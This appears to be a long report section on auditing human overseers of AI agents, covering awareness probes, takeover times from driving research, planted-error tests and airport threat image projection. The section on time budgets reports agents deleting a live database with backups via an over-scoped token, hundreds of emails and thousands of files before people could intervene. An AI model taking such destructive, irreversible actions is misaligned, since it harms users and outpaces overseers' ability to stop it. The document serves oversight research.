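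A low projection score is hard to interpret here, because someone who doesn't understand the current state of the records can hardly predict what will happen to them. If comprehension had been good and only projection poor, the overseer probably wouldn't know how the agent works through a task. They would tend to step in late, and showing them the agent's next few planned steps might help.

Twenty questions per level are enough to spot a large problem but not to rank overseers. A score of 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of correct answers from about 32% to 77%.

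### How well the probes detect differences

The most favourable evidence for SAGAT comes from Endsley's 2021 *Human Factors* review of 243 studies. She reports a sensitivity of 94% for SAGAT, compared with 73% for real-time probes and 64% for SPAM.

A sensitivity of 94% means that in 94% of studies, SAGAT detected a difference that the researchers expected to find between conditions, such as between two displays or between experts and novices. It doesn't mean that SAGAT identifies 94% of unaware overseers. A method can be good at detecting differences between groups and still be too imprecise to judge one person.

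The 94% also covers only the 64 studies that used SAGAT as Endsley intended. Across all 152 studies with a sensitivity score, the figure was 85.5%. If SPAM's 64% includes studies that used the method badly, 85.5% is the fairer figure to compare it with.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, raise a more serious problem with how Endsley scored the studies. They say she counted a study as a success if it had even one significant result, however many comparisons it made. They concentrate on her results for performance but say the sensitivity scores have the same flaw. A study that compares two groups on ten questions has about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant difference even if the groups are equally aware, assuming the questions are independent and the usual 5% threshold applies. Analysing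 the results by level or by question was one of Endsley's criteria for using SAGAT properly, so some of the rise from 85.5% to 94% may reflect more chances to find a significant result.

Moens and colleagues found more evidence for SAGAT's validity than for that of any other tool, but most of it comes from two reviews by Endsley, who invented the method. They are somewhat reassured that many different researchers carried out the more than 200 underlying studies. They found little evidence on SAGAT's reliability, meaning whether it gives consistent results, and none on the reliability of real-time probes. In one SAGAT study of nursing students, a standard measure of how consistently the questions measure the same thing ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

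### Awareness and performance

An auditor most needs to know whether people who score well on probes also do the job well. Endsley's review reported average correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM.

Bakdash and colleagues showed that these averages leave out about half the evidence, because Endsley included only correlations that were positive and at least marginally significant. In a study of 24 people, the median size, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be included. An average of such results can't fall below about 0.27, even if awareness is unrelated to performance. When Bakdash and colleagues analysed all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers, the average was 0.29, compared with 0.46 for the filtered results.

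The critique shares some authors with a full meta-analysis, *The validity of situation awareness for performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2022), and used part of its data. The meta-analysis, later published in *Theoretical Issues in Ergonomics Science*, covers ten measures of awareness and 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers. The average correlation was 0.26.

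Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in performance that awareness accounts for, which is about 7%. The other 93% is left to skill, motivation, the controls, luck and measurement error. If both scores follow a bell curve, someone with above-average awareness has about a 58% chance of performing above average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

Individual correlations also vary widely around the average, with a plausible range of −0.15 to 0.60. At 0.60, awareness would account for 36% of the variance, and the 58% chance would rise to 70%. At −0.15, people with better awareness would do slightly worse. An organisation that writes its own probes can't know in advance where in this range their correlation with performance will fall.

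A probe score tests what the overseer knows, so it is a more direct indicator than a glance or a confidence rating, but its link with the capacity to intervene needs checking just as much.

### What defenders of the probes reply

Defenders of the probes accept that awareness doesn't guarantee good performance. Green and colleagues say that good awareness makes good decisions more likely, but that people can still choose or act badly. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, strongly endorses the concept and distinguishes awareness from decision and action. Wattearachchi and colleagues cite a study in which performance alone would have given the wrong impression of awareness. Pilots of a new fighter aircraft had better awareness but still performed below their potential, partly because they hadn't yet adapted their tactics to what they now knew.

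This is a good defence of probes as a measure of awareness. It doesn't help an organisation that wants to use them to certify overseers, because it assumes that people can have good awareness and still perform poorly, or the reverse.

Endsley has also argued that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. This seems right, and it could explain much of the weak correlation, because a total score can hide how well one relevant question predicts performance. Suppose an overseer knows a crucial fact 60% of the time. They stop the resulting error in 70% of the cases where they know the fact, and in 10% of those where they don't. The correlation between knowing the fact and stopping the error is then 0.59. If the auditor instead adds up the answers to 15 independent and equally hard questions, only one of which concerns that fact, the correlation between the total and stopping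 the error is 0.59 divided by the square root of 15, or about 0.15.

Bakdash and colleagues accept that a probabilistic link won't appear in every result. They object that Endsley chose the relevant correlations by looking at which were significant, so evidence against her theory could hardly count. An auditor can avoid this problem by deciding before the test which fact each kind of error depends on, then reporting the answers to the question about that fact, whatever the result.

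The example also suggests that a low score predicts failure more reliably than a high score predicts success. An overseer who doesn't know the crucial fact stops only one error in ten, but one who knows it still misses three in ten.

Another possibility is that the relationship is curved. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) report a curved relationship between team awareness and performance in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*. An ordinary correlation can understate such a relationship because it measures how closely results follow a straight line.

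*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer meta-analysis in *Ergonomics*, combines 265 results from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024. It finds a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. Researchers often call a correlation of around 0.3 moderate, so this may be much the same as the earlier finding, although it sounds more encouraging. Of the factors examined, the type of task had the strongest association with awareness, which is another reason not to assume that results from cockpits will hold for people who review software.

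### Predicting awareness from the body

If sensors could estimate awareness continuously, nobody would have to interrupt the overseer. Eye tracking is the obvious candidate, but it mostly measures what people look at, which relates to perception. Moens and colleagues report that only four of ten studies comparing eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant found a significant correlation for at least one eye measure.

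Smith and colleagues tried to predict all three levels at once. Their 31 participants spent 24 minutes managing a simulated aircraft's fuel, radio, warning lights and autopilot, with 12 pauses for questions. Six kinds of sensor recorded brain activity (electrical signals and blood oxygen), eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweat. The researchers built statistical models on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

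They measured success by the share of the variation in unseen scores that a model predicted. This measure is 1 if the predictions are perfect, 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average, and below 0 if they are worse than that.

| Model | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sensor data in one model | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Separate predictions from six sensors, combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
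| Same method, eye tracking and electrical brain activity only | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

The signals seem to contain some information about awareness. When the researchers shuffled the scores so they no longer matched the recordings, none of the 50 resulting sets of models did as well as the original models. But the single model couldn't predict comprehension at all, and comprehension is probably what overseers of AI agents most often lack. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions may not yet be accurate enough for real operations.

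The results may also somewhat overstate how well the models work. The researchers built and tested the models on data from the same participants, so the study doesn't show how well they would work on someone new. The researchers also averaged each awareness score with those from the pauses just before and after it. Neighbouring averages therefore share two of their three scores, so a model could predict a "new" average better because its training data included the neighbours. Shuffling the scores doesn't rule this out, because it also separates neighbouring averages.

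Festa and colleagues found that an index of engagement based on electrical brain activity predicted SAGAT scores even after they accounted for workload, difficulty and performance. Blood oxygen in the brain did not correlate with awareness. The electrical measures also distinguished people doing the tasks from people only monitoring them, with 76% accuracy. But an organisation already knows which of its staff are only monitoring, and needs to find out which of them have lost track of what is happening.

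Even a good prediction of awareness would be a weak guide to performance. If a model explains 48% of the variance in awareness, its predictions correlate about 0.69 with awareness. If awareness correlates 0.26 with performance, and the sensors relate to performance only through awareness, those predictions would correlate about 0.18 with performance and explain about 3% of its variance.

Sensor readings may still be related to performance. Moens and colleagues note that in some studies eye measures didn't correlate with awareness scores but were more closely related to performance than those scores were. An organisation that wants to use sensors would therefore do better to compare their readings directly with the errors its overseers catch.

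## Measuring how long a takeover takes and how well it goes

An overseer who knows that an AI agent is about to delete the only copy of a file still has to stop it in time. Most research on how quickly people can take control comes from conditionally automated (Level 3) driving, where the driver may read or watch a film until the car meets something it can't handle and asks them to take over. Takeover time is the time from this request, or another cue to intervene, until the person acts on the system. Takeover quality is how well the person then intervenes, such as whether the driver avoids a crash without swerving into someone else.

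### Starting and stopping the clock

Suppose a driver is watching a film as the car approaches a crashed vehicle on a motorway.

| Event | Time since the crashed vehicle came into view | Time since the request |
|---|---|---|
| The crashed vehicle comes into view | 0.0 s | |
| The car asks the driver to take over | 3.0 s | 0.0 s |
| The driver looks at the road | 3.7 s | 0.7 s |
| The driver grips the wheel | 4.5 s | 1.5 s |
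| The driver starts steering around the vehicle | 5.9 s | 2.9 s |
| The car is steady in the next lane | 11.0 s | 8.0 s |

A researcher could truthfully report that this driver responded in 0.7, 1.5, 2.9 or 8 seconds, and could add three seconds to any of these by starting the clock when the hazard came into view. None of these times shows when the driver noticed the crashed vehicle, because people can look at the road without noticing what is on it.

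The international standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as ending when manual driving starts. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that researchers interpret this in two ways. Some measure to the first physical sign of readiness, such as putting a hand on the wheel or pressing a button. Others measure to the first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or moving the brake pedal more than 10% of its travel. The takeover time of the driver in the table would be 1.5 seconds by the first method and 2.9 seconds by the second.

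The choice can also hide how hard a situation is. The review cites studies in which the time people took to get physically ready hardly changed between situations, probably because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. A test that measures only this time could give similar results for easy and difficult takeovers. The 2-degree threshold is better but imperfect, because a driver who jerks the wheel in alarm will also exceed it.

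Choosing when to start the clock needs as much care. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, excluded studies that gave drivers two cues at different moments. In one, the obstacle was visible three seconds before the request to take over, so it was unclear which cue the drivers had responded to. An overseer who has to find errors unaided gets no request, so the clock should start at the first usable sign of the error, which is also when the time budget starts.

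### What makes people faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, which gives a better idea of what causes the differences.

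| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget, compared with a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no other task | +0.29 s |
| Request to take over, compared with no request | −0.58 s |
| Alert with sound or vibration, compared with a visual alert alone | −1.41 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |

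The figures for sound and vibration come from five or fewer studies each, and the sizes of the other effects are also uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a single model to all 520 averages, a handheld device still added time, but only about 0.6 seconds, less than half the figure in the table. Age made no consistent difference.

The same model estimates an average takeover time of 2.15 seconds in a highly urgent situation and 3.43 seconds in one with low urgency. Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing the ability to act quickly from the motivation to do so. A driver with plenty of time will sensibly check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. A slow response in a relaxed drill is therefore weak evidence that an overseer couldn't have acted faster, and an auditor who wants to know how fast overseers can act has to make the drill urgent.

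People took over about a second faster the second time, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. The average of 2.72 seconds therefore probably understates how long a driver takes when a request comes as a surprise. Repeated drills may understate overseers' response times in the same way. An auditor should report each overseer's first unannounced drill separately, because real emergencies will more often resemble that one.

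Some of the findings may not apply to office work. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that moving the arms from another task to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the alert. That could explain much of the delay associated with handheld devices, but a programmer's hands are usually on the keyboard already.

Simulators may also give different times from real cars. The review by Liang and colleagues cites a study of 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers and calculates an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. Differences in the drivers, the situations and when each manufacturer stopped timing could all have contributed to the gap.

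Zhang and colleagues measured only takeover time, but a short time can be a bad sign. They cite experiments in which drivers under pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

### How much time to allow

A time budget has to cover more than the takeover time, because the driver still needs to steer or brake after taking control. Liang and colleagues express this as:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

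Experiments commonly use a time budget of 7 seconds, but the studies in the review recommend budgets from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the recommended budgets left a 6-second buffer after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so most of the budget was for what happens after the first deliberate input.

The 6-second buffer partly reflects which budgets researchers chose to test. In 8 of the 11 studies the review tabulates, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. A study that tests 4 and 7 seconds can show that 7 is better, but not that 7 is enough. Some researchers also judged success by collisions and others by comfort. The review identified 38 measures of how a takeover turned out and no agreed standard for combining them.

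The paper proposes that outcomes improve as the time budget grows, peak and then slowly get worse. It suggests that drivers may mistake very early requests for false alarms and ignore them. This is plausible, but the paper presents the curve as a hypothesis and doesn't fit it to data. There is much stronger evidence that giving people enough time helps than that giving them too much does harm.

They would also like cars to predict each driver's takeover time and adjust the time budget to match. The car has to make this prediction before it issues the takeover request, so it cannot use measurements available only after the takeover has begun.

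### Awareness and spare capacity

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) measured both the speed and quality of takeovers in a simulator. Each of 57 drivers did nine takeovers, with different amounts of traffic and a memory task of varying difficulty. The car beeped three times and displayed a message seven seconds before it would have hit a crash ahead. The driver had to press a button, take control and change lanes. After exclusions, the researchers analysed 466 takeovers.

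They compared situation awareness and spare capacity (how far a driver's ability exceeds the demands of the task) as possible explanations for how well drivers performed. They started with a statistical model that included only the drivers' characteristics, such as age and experience, and checked how much adding each factor reduced its prediction error.

| Outcome | Reduction from adding awareness | Reduction from adding spare capacity |
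|---|---|---|
| Time to press the button | 9% | 3% (not significant) |
| Time to look at the road | 10% | 1% (not significant) |
| Time to first deliberate input | 6% | 12% |
| Sharpest steering | 3% (not significant) | 10% |
| Hardest acceleration | 1% (not significant) | 14% |
| Hardest braking | 3% (not significant) | 13% |
| Closest approach to a collision, in seconds | None | 3% (not significant) |

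Drivers with higher awareness pressed the button and looked at the road sooner, but spare capacity mattered more for deliberate control and for how smoothly they drove. An auditor's conclusion about which factor was more important would therefore depend on whether they timed the button press or examined the steering.

How the researchers measured awareness limits what this shows. They used SART-based self-ratings and eye movements from the 30 seconds before the request, rather than awareness probes. Because drivers gave the ratings after each takeover, they may have judged their earlier awareness partly by how quickly they had just reacted.

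Spare capacity had an even greater advantage because drivers rated their own ability and the demands of the task after the takeover, and the eye measures were taken during it. Someone who takes longer to change lanes has more time to look in the mirrors, so the number of looks helps to "predict" a long takeover. The result supports giving overseers some spare capacity, but it is weak evidence that measuring that capacity could identify a poor takeover in advance.

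Neither addition significantly improved predictions of how close drivers came to a collision, the outcome most directly related to safety. Smooth driving is more comfortable and less likely to surprise other drivers, but sometimes a driver has to brake hard to avoid a crash. The review also notes that distance from a collision is not enough on its own to judge a takeover, since a driver can score well on it by braking abruptly.

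### Why an audit needs the distribution

An average takeover time of three or four seconds seems safe with a seven-second budget, but takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. A common way to model this is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Suppose the median is 3 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.5. About two thirds of takeovers then last between 1.8 and 4.9 seconds, and the mean is 3.4. The share that takes more than seven seconds is:

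1 − Φ((ln 7 − ln 3) / 0.5) = 1 − Φ(1.69) ≈ 4.5%

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. About one takeover in 22 would miss the deadline, although the average takeover uses less than half the available time. An ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would give only about half as many missed deadlines.

A log standard deviation of 0.5 is realistic for groups of drivers. In the 14 studies that reported both a mean and a median, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12% higher, which corresponds to a log standard deviation of about 0.48 if the times are lognormal. The share of late takeovers depends strongly on this spread. With the same median of 3 seconds, a log standard deviation of 0.3 would make about 1 takeover in 400 late, and one of 0.8 would make about 1 in 7 late.

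Conditions that slow takeovers on average also tend to make takeover times more variable. Across 397 conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation. In the lognormal example, raising the median from 3 to 4 seconds while keeping the log standard deviation at 0.5 increases both the mean and the standard deviation of takeover times by a third, and roughly triples the share of late takeovers, from 4.5% to 13%.

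The 4.5% also covers only drivers who haven't started to act after seven seconds. If drivers need two seconds to steer clear, they have to start within five, and about 15% won't. The time available can also vary. If it has a median of seven seconds and the same proportional spread as the takeover times, and the two are independent, about 12% of takeovers start after the deadline, even without counting the time to steer.

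Average takeover times are especially misleading when some people never respond. Zhang and colleagues note that studies left such people out of the calculation. In the simulator study, Liang and colleagues excluded 16 takeovers in which the driver took control before the request or forgot to press the button. These exclusions make sense for studying response times, but an auditor should count a missing response as a failure. If 95 overseers respond in three seconds on average and 5 never respond, the average is still three seconds even though at least 5% of the interventions have failed.

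Measuring how often takeovers are late takes many drills. If 4.5% of takeovers are late, an auditor who runs 20 drills has about a 40% chance of seeing no late takeovers. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, the auditor needs about 60 drills with no late takeovers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their averages can't determine a safe time budget, because crashes depend on the extreme cases.

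### Time budgets for AI agents

The time to intervene usually runs out when an AI agent does something that nobody can undo. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which a programming agent called Cursor deleted the live database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. A person reading 250 words a minute can read about 37 words in that time. The agent was using an access token issued for managing web domains that also allowed it to delete live data, so even an overseer who read the command in time might not have known that it could do so.

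Wang and colleagues classified 695 reported incidents involving AI agents, including chatbots. In 60 of them, the failure was visible but people had no meaningful chance to stop it before it took effect, and 54 of these involved highly autonomous agents. In 42 incidents, someone recognised a problem but failed to regain control. In one of these, Yue's agent deleted more than 200 emails before she could stop it. These counts can't show how common such failures are, because an agent that someone stops in time rarely makes the news.

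Some harm builds up gradually, so there is no single deadline for stopping it. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files at that rate. If the pace was steady, stopping it after 30 seconds would have saved about 70% of the files. For errors like this, an auditor should record how much damage the agent has done by the time it stops.

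Researchers have published very little on how long people take to stop an AI agent, even in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users interrupt Claude Code in 5% of turns and more experienced users in around 9%, but these figures measure how often people interrupt, not how quickly. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests how well web agents handle interruptions, which affects how well a takeover goes. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that people sometimes take over before anything has gone wrong, to avoid mistakes they couldn't undo. An auditor who measured only responses to an alarm would miss these early takeovers.

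The best recent evidence on whether overseers would notice a problem comes from people waiting for agents to finish. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) recorded 16 people using agents to build small web tools or generate videos. With the ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 seconds. People spent 35% of their waiting time on other browser tabs and left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits. Some also left the browser or picked up their phones, so the total share of time they spent looking away from the agent was probably higher. If an agent starts deleting files while its user is looking elsewhere, the user could take longer to notice than the total time available to intervene.

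Watching the agent didn't guarantee that people understood what it was doing, either. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 other users. Ten said they often watched the agent for errors, and one had caught it looking in the wrong folder, but they mostly found its running account of its work illegible.

### Timing an intervention on an agent

An organisation that wants to know whether its overseers can stop an agent in time will therefore have to measure it. It can divide the time needed into four parts:

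time needed = time to notice + time to reconstruct what the agent did + time to send a command + delay before the command takes effect

To measure the first part, the auditor has to decide before the drill which event counts as the first usable sign, such as a log entry for a failed copy. Otherwise the auditor may be tempted to start timing when the overseer reacts.

For the second, the auditor can show the overseer a recording and time how long they take to explain correctly what the agent has changed and whether anyone can reverse it. A quick but wrong explanation should count as a failure. The length of the recording also matters, because an overseer who can reconstruct ten steps in a minute may need far longer for a hundred. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites Pan and colleagues' finding that 68% of deployed agent systems run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

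The last part of a takeover depends on the software, and the auditor can time it without an overseer by sending stop commands at random moments while the agent works on a copy of the real system. The auditor should measure the time until the agent's last change to the copy. A message saying "stopped" doesn't prove that the agent has stopped, because an action that has already started may continue in the background. The auditor should repeat the test from every device that overseers use, including their phones.

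The agent in the awareness example copies customer records to a new database and then deletes the originals. Suppose a failed copy appears in the log 100 seconds before the agent deletes the originals. In drills, the overseer takes a median of 60 seconds to notice, work out what happened and send the stop command, and the agent takes another 15 seconds to stop. The total is 75 seconds, which seems to leave a comfortable margin of 25 seconds before the deletion.

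The overseer has to send the stop command within 85 seconds. If their times are lognormal with a log standard deviation of 0.5, they will be late about 24% of the time. Software that stops the agent within 2 seconds of the command would reduce this to 16%. Making the agent wait another ten minutes before it deletes anything would reduce it almost to zero if the overseer is present. With a budget of nine seconds, no realistic amount of practice would be enough, and the organisation would have to make the action reversible or require approval before the action starts. Approval removes the deadline, but it works only if the overseer judges the request properly.

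Stopping an agent quickly can also cause harm. If the overseer halts it halfway through moving a batch of records from one database to another, some records may be in both and others in neither. An auditor should check what state the system is in afterwards, how long it takes to repair, and whether the agent was doing anything wrong when it was stopped.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) has a good way to score that last point. It pauses an agent before each irreversible action and asks an overseer to allow the action or replace it. Both missed errors and needless interventions count against the overseer. The overseer is another AI model, but an auditor could run the same test with people and time their decisions. Because people in the paused test know when to look and have as long as they need, the auditor would also have to run some drills without pauses to find out who acts in time.

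## Planting known errors to measure detection

Awareness questions and stop drills each test part of an overseer's job. An auditor can test noticing, understanding and rejecting together by planting known errors in the overseer's ordinary work and counting how many the overseer stops. The main alternative, having experts recheck finished work, is slow when errors are rare. If 2 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, experts would have to recheck about 30,000 outputs to find 60 errors.

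### Building the test

Suppose an AI agent proposes refunds for an online shop, and an overseer approves or rejects each one. The auditor starts by collecting past refund errors from complaints, corrections and incident reports. These might include wrong amounts and payments to the wrong customer.

The auditor should also include omissions among the planted errors, such as a refund where the agent never checked whether the goods had come back. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and did about as well on omissions as on factual mistakes. The AI reviewers tested in the paper had particular trouble with omissions. Therefore, if an organisation uses an AI reviewer to filter an agent's work, omissions may make up a large share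 of the errors left for people to catch.

A test built from errors that overseers caught in the past will be too easy, although those errors are the easiest to collect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) planted mammograms in the work of a hospital's breast screening service, including some that a radiologist had originally read as normal although the tumour was visible in retrospect. An auditor can likewise reuse AI errors that passed review and came to light later, though these still leave out the errors that nobody ever found.

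A planted refund also has to look like the agent's other work. An overseer who looks up the customer and finds no record will realise something is odd. Evans and colleagues gave each planted mammogram a fictitious name and identity number and a suitable medical history, and none of the radiologists reported recognising one. An auditor can check this in advance by showing colleagues equal numbers of real and planted errors and asking which are which. If the planted errors are convincing, the colleagues will be right only about half the time.

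If the overseer approves a planted refund, no money should leave the company. The auditor can mark planted refunds in a field that the overseer can't see, have the payment software refuse any refund with that mark, and check that this works before the test begins. The auditor also needs to prevent needless follow-up when the overseer catches a planted error. When radiologists tried to file an abnormal report on a planted case, Evans and colleagues told them it was planted, so nobody tried to call back a patient who didn't exist. If a planted error replaces a real request, as in Anthropic's study of permission prompts, someone has to deal with the original request separately.

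The auditor then counts catches and false alarms. It helps if the overseer gives a short reason for each rejection, because an overseer who rejects a payment to the wrong customer only because the amount seems high hasn't caught the error. To count false alarms, the auditor needs outputs that are known to be correct. Evans and colleagues planted 50 mammograms from women who had stayed free of cancer for at least two years, alongside 50 that showed cancer. Without known-correct outputs, someone has to check every real refund that the overseer rejects.

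The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors got through:

total real errors ≈ real errors caught / catch rate on planted errors

If overseers catch 80% of the planted errors and 40 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, and they missed 10. But this estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If overseers caught only half of the real errors, there were 80, and they missed 40.

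### Knowing about the test

Overseers who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual, like the participant in Dissanayake's study who came to expect "a trap". An auditor can look for this by comparing how overseers handle ordinary work before and during the test. If they take longer over each refund and reject more of them during the test, the measured catch rate is probably higher than their usual one.

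Unpredictable timing is the best protection against overseers being more careful than usual because they know they are being tested. The radiologists in the mammogram study had all agreed to take part, but the planted cases arrived over nine months, mixed in with thousands of real ones, and it is hard to stay unusually careful for that long.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss something they rarely see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the displays they searched contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In real cancer screening and baggage checks, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) put the rate of targets well below 1% in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

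Evans and colleagues tested whether the effect occurs in experts at work. Their planted cases raised the share of mammograms showing cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and each planted case went to one of 14 radiologists. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 planted cases, half of which showed cancer, in a laboratory session.

| | Ordinary work (about 1% cancer) | Laboratory (50% cancer) |
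|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in ordinary work. In the laboratory, all six found 7 of those 15, and at least one found each of the other 8. So all 15 were visible, at least to someone who expected to see them.

One explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before reporting something rare, which is usually sensible but makes them miss more real cases. This may not fully explain why the radiologists' catch rate fell from 88% to 70%. If they had only become stricter, then under the standard bell-curve model of signal detection their false alarm rate would have fallen from 27% to about 10%, but it fell only to 20%. They may also have searched less thoroughly, although 50 healthy cases are too few to be sure.

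The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, including that the radiologists knew no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less careful, so it can't easily explain why they did better there. For an auditor, the size of the gap matters more than its cause. Testing an overseer on 100 outputs, half of them wrong, is quick and convenient, but it could show a catch rate of 88% for someone who catches 70% at work.

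Adding reviewers won't necessarily improve detection. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of those, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. Voting makes a group more accurate only if its members are right more often than not. Letting any single reviewer stop an output would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

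### Threat image projection

Airports have used planted errors for at least two decades. Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener should flag the bag, and the software then shows that the threat was fictional. This helps screeners stay familiar with rare threats and measures each screener's hit rate, the share of projected threats they catch.

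Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate have to retrain and pass an image test before they can go back to screening. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checks screeners' scores monthly and sends those who miss a secret target for more training, according to GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US government's audit office.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. Fifty-one of the airport's screeners then judged 600 of the projected images and rated 34% as unrealistic. In some of these, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, while in others it was somewhere no attacker would put it, such as on top of a small purse.

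Unrealistic threats are generally easier to spot, so Riz à Porta and colleagues think the hit rate probably overstates how often screeners would find a real threat. Worse, screeners might learn to look for flaws in the images instead of for weapons. Their scores would then rise while their ability to find a real bomb stayed the same or declined.

The scores seem better suited to comparing screeners. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that people with higher hit rates also do better on a threat-detection certification test. This is reassuring, but agreement between two tests doesn't establish that either predicts performance against a real attacker.

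Screeners rated 65% of the images as unrealistic when the software had projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% when the threat was inside a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend using bags more often but keeping some threats in trays, because screeners might otherwise stop checking trays. Similarly, if an auditor plants errors in an AI agent's work only in large refunds, because those are easiest to fake, overseers may learn to approve small refunds without checking them.

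Another kind of check is the covert test, in which people try to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. GAO reports that TSA ran about 6,500 of these a year in one programme. In 2015, Department of Homeland Security teams got weapons or explosives through 95% of the time, according to Good Morning America. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives 95% as the rate at which baggage screeners miss threats. But GAO notes that the department's 2015 tests also covered checkpoint equipment and procedures, so the figure can't be compared with a hit rate on projected images. An organisation that oversees AI needs both kinds of test, because even an excellent overseer can't stop an error that never reaches the review queue.

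Even a large, well-funded programme can produce poor data. GAO reports that TSA judged the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes to be unreliable. GAO also found that some airports did not send their complete projection results to the national database, which limited TSA's ability to use them to improve training.

### Doctors supervising an AI that gets worse

The tests so far keep the error rate roughly constant, but an AI system can also deteriorate while people are using it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated this in a randomised experiment. They asked 30 practising doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system gave an answer for each recording. The researchers told participants that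 the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but edited its answers so that their accuracy fell after every ten recordings.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half had to classify the recording first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. Requiring an initial answer is a popular way to discourage people from copying a machine. It also let the researchers measure how well that group did unaided.

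| Recordings | AI's accuracy | Accuracy of participants with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81% |
| 11–20 | 60% | Better than the AI, worse than unaided |
| 21–30 | 50% | Better than the AI, worse than unaided |
| 31–40 | 0% | 58%, worse than unaided |

In the first ten recordings, the AI made only one error, so participants would have scored 90% by copying it. They scored 81%, which implies that they rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct answers. In the last ten, every AI answer was wrong, so participants' accuracy is also the share of errors they caught, compared with an expected 50% from tossing a coin.

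Few participants realised that the AI was getting worse. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned it unprompted afterwards, and 18 said they had noticed it when researchers asked them about changes in the system. Yet they disagreed with the AI on between 9% and 29% of the first ten recordings and on 58% of the last ten. Software that tracked how often doctors overrule an AI could have flagged the decline that most of them missed. An override rate is a poor measure of an overseer's ability, but a sudden change in it may be a good sign that the AI has changed.

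Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's did not improve accuracy. In the last ten recordings, participants who did this ended up 52% accurate, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, so the study is better evidence against a large benefit than for any harm.

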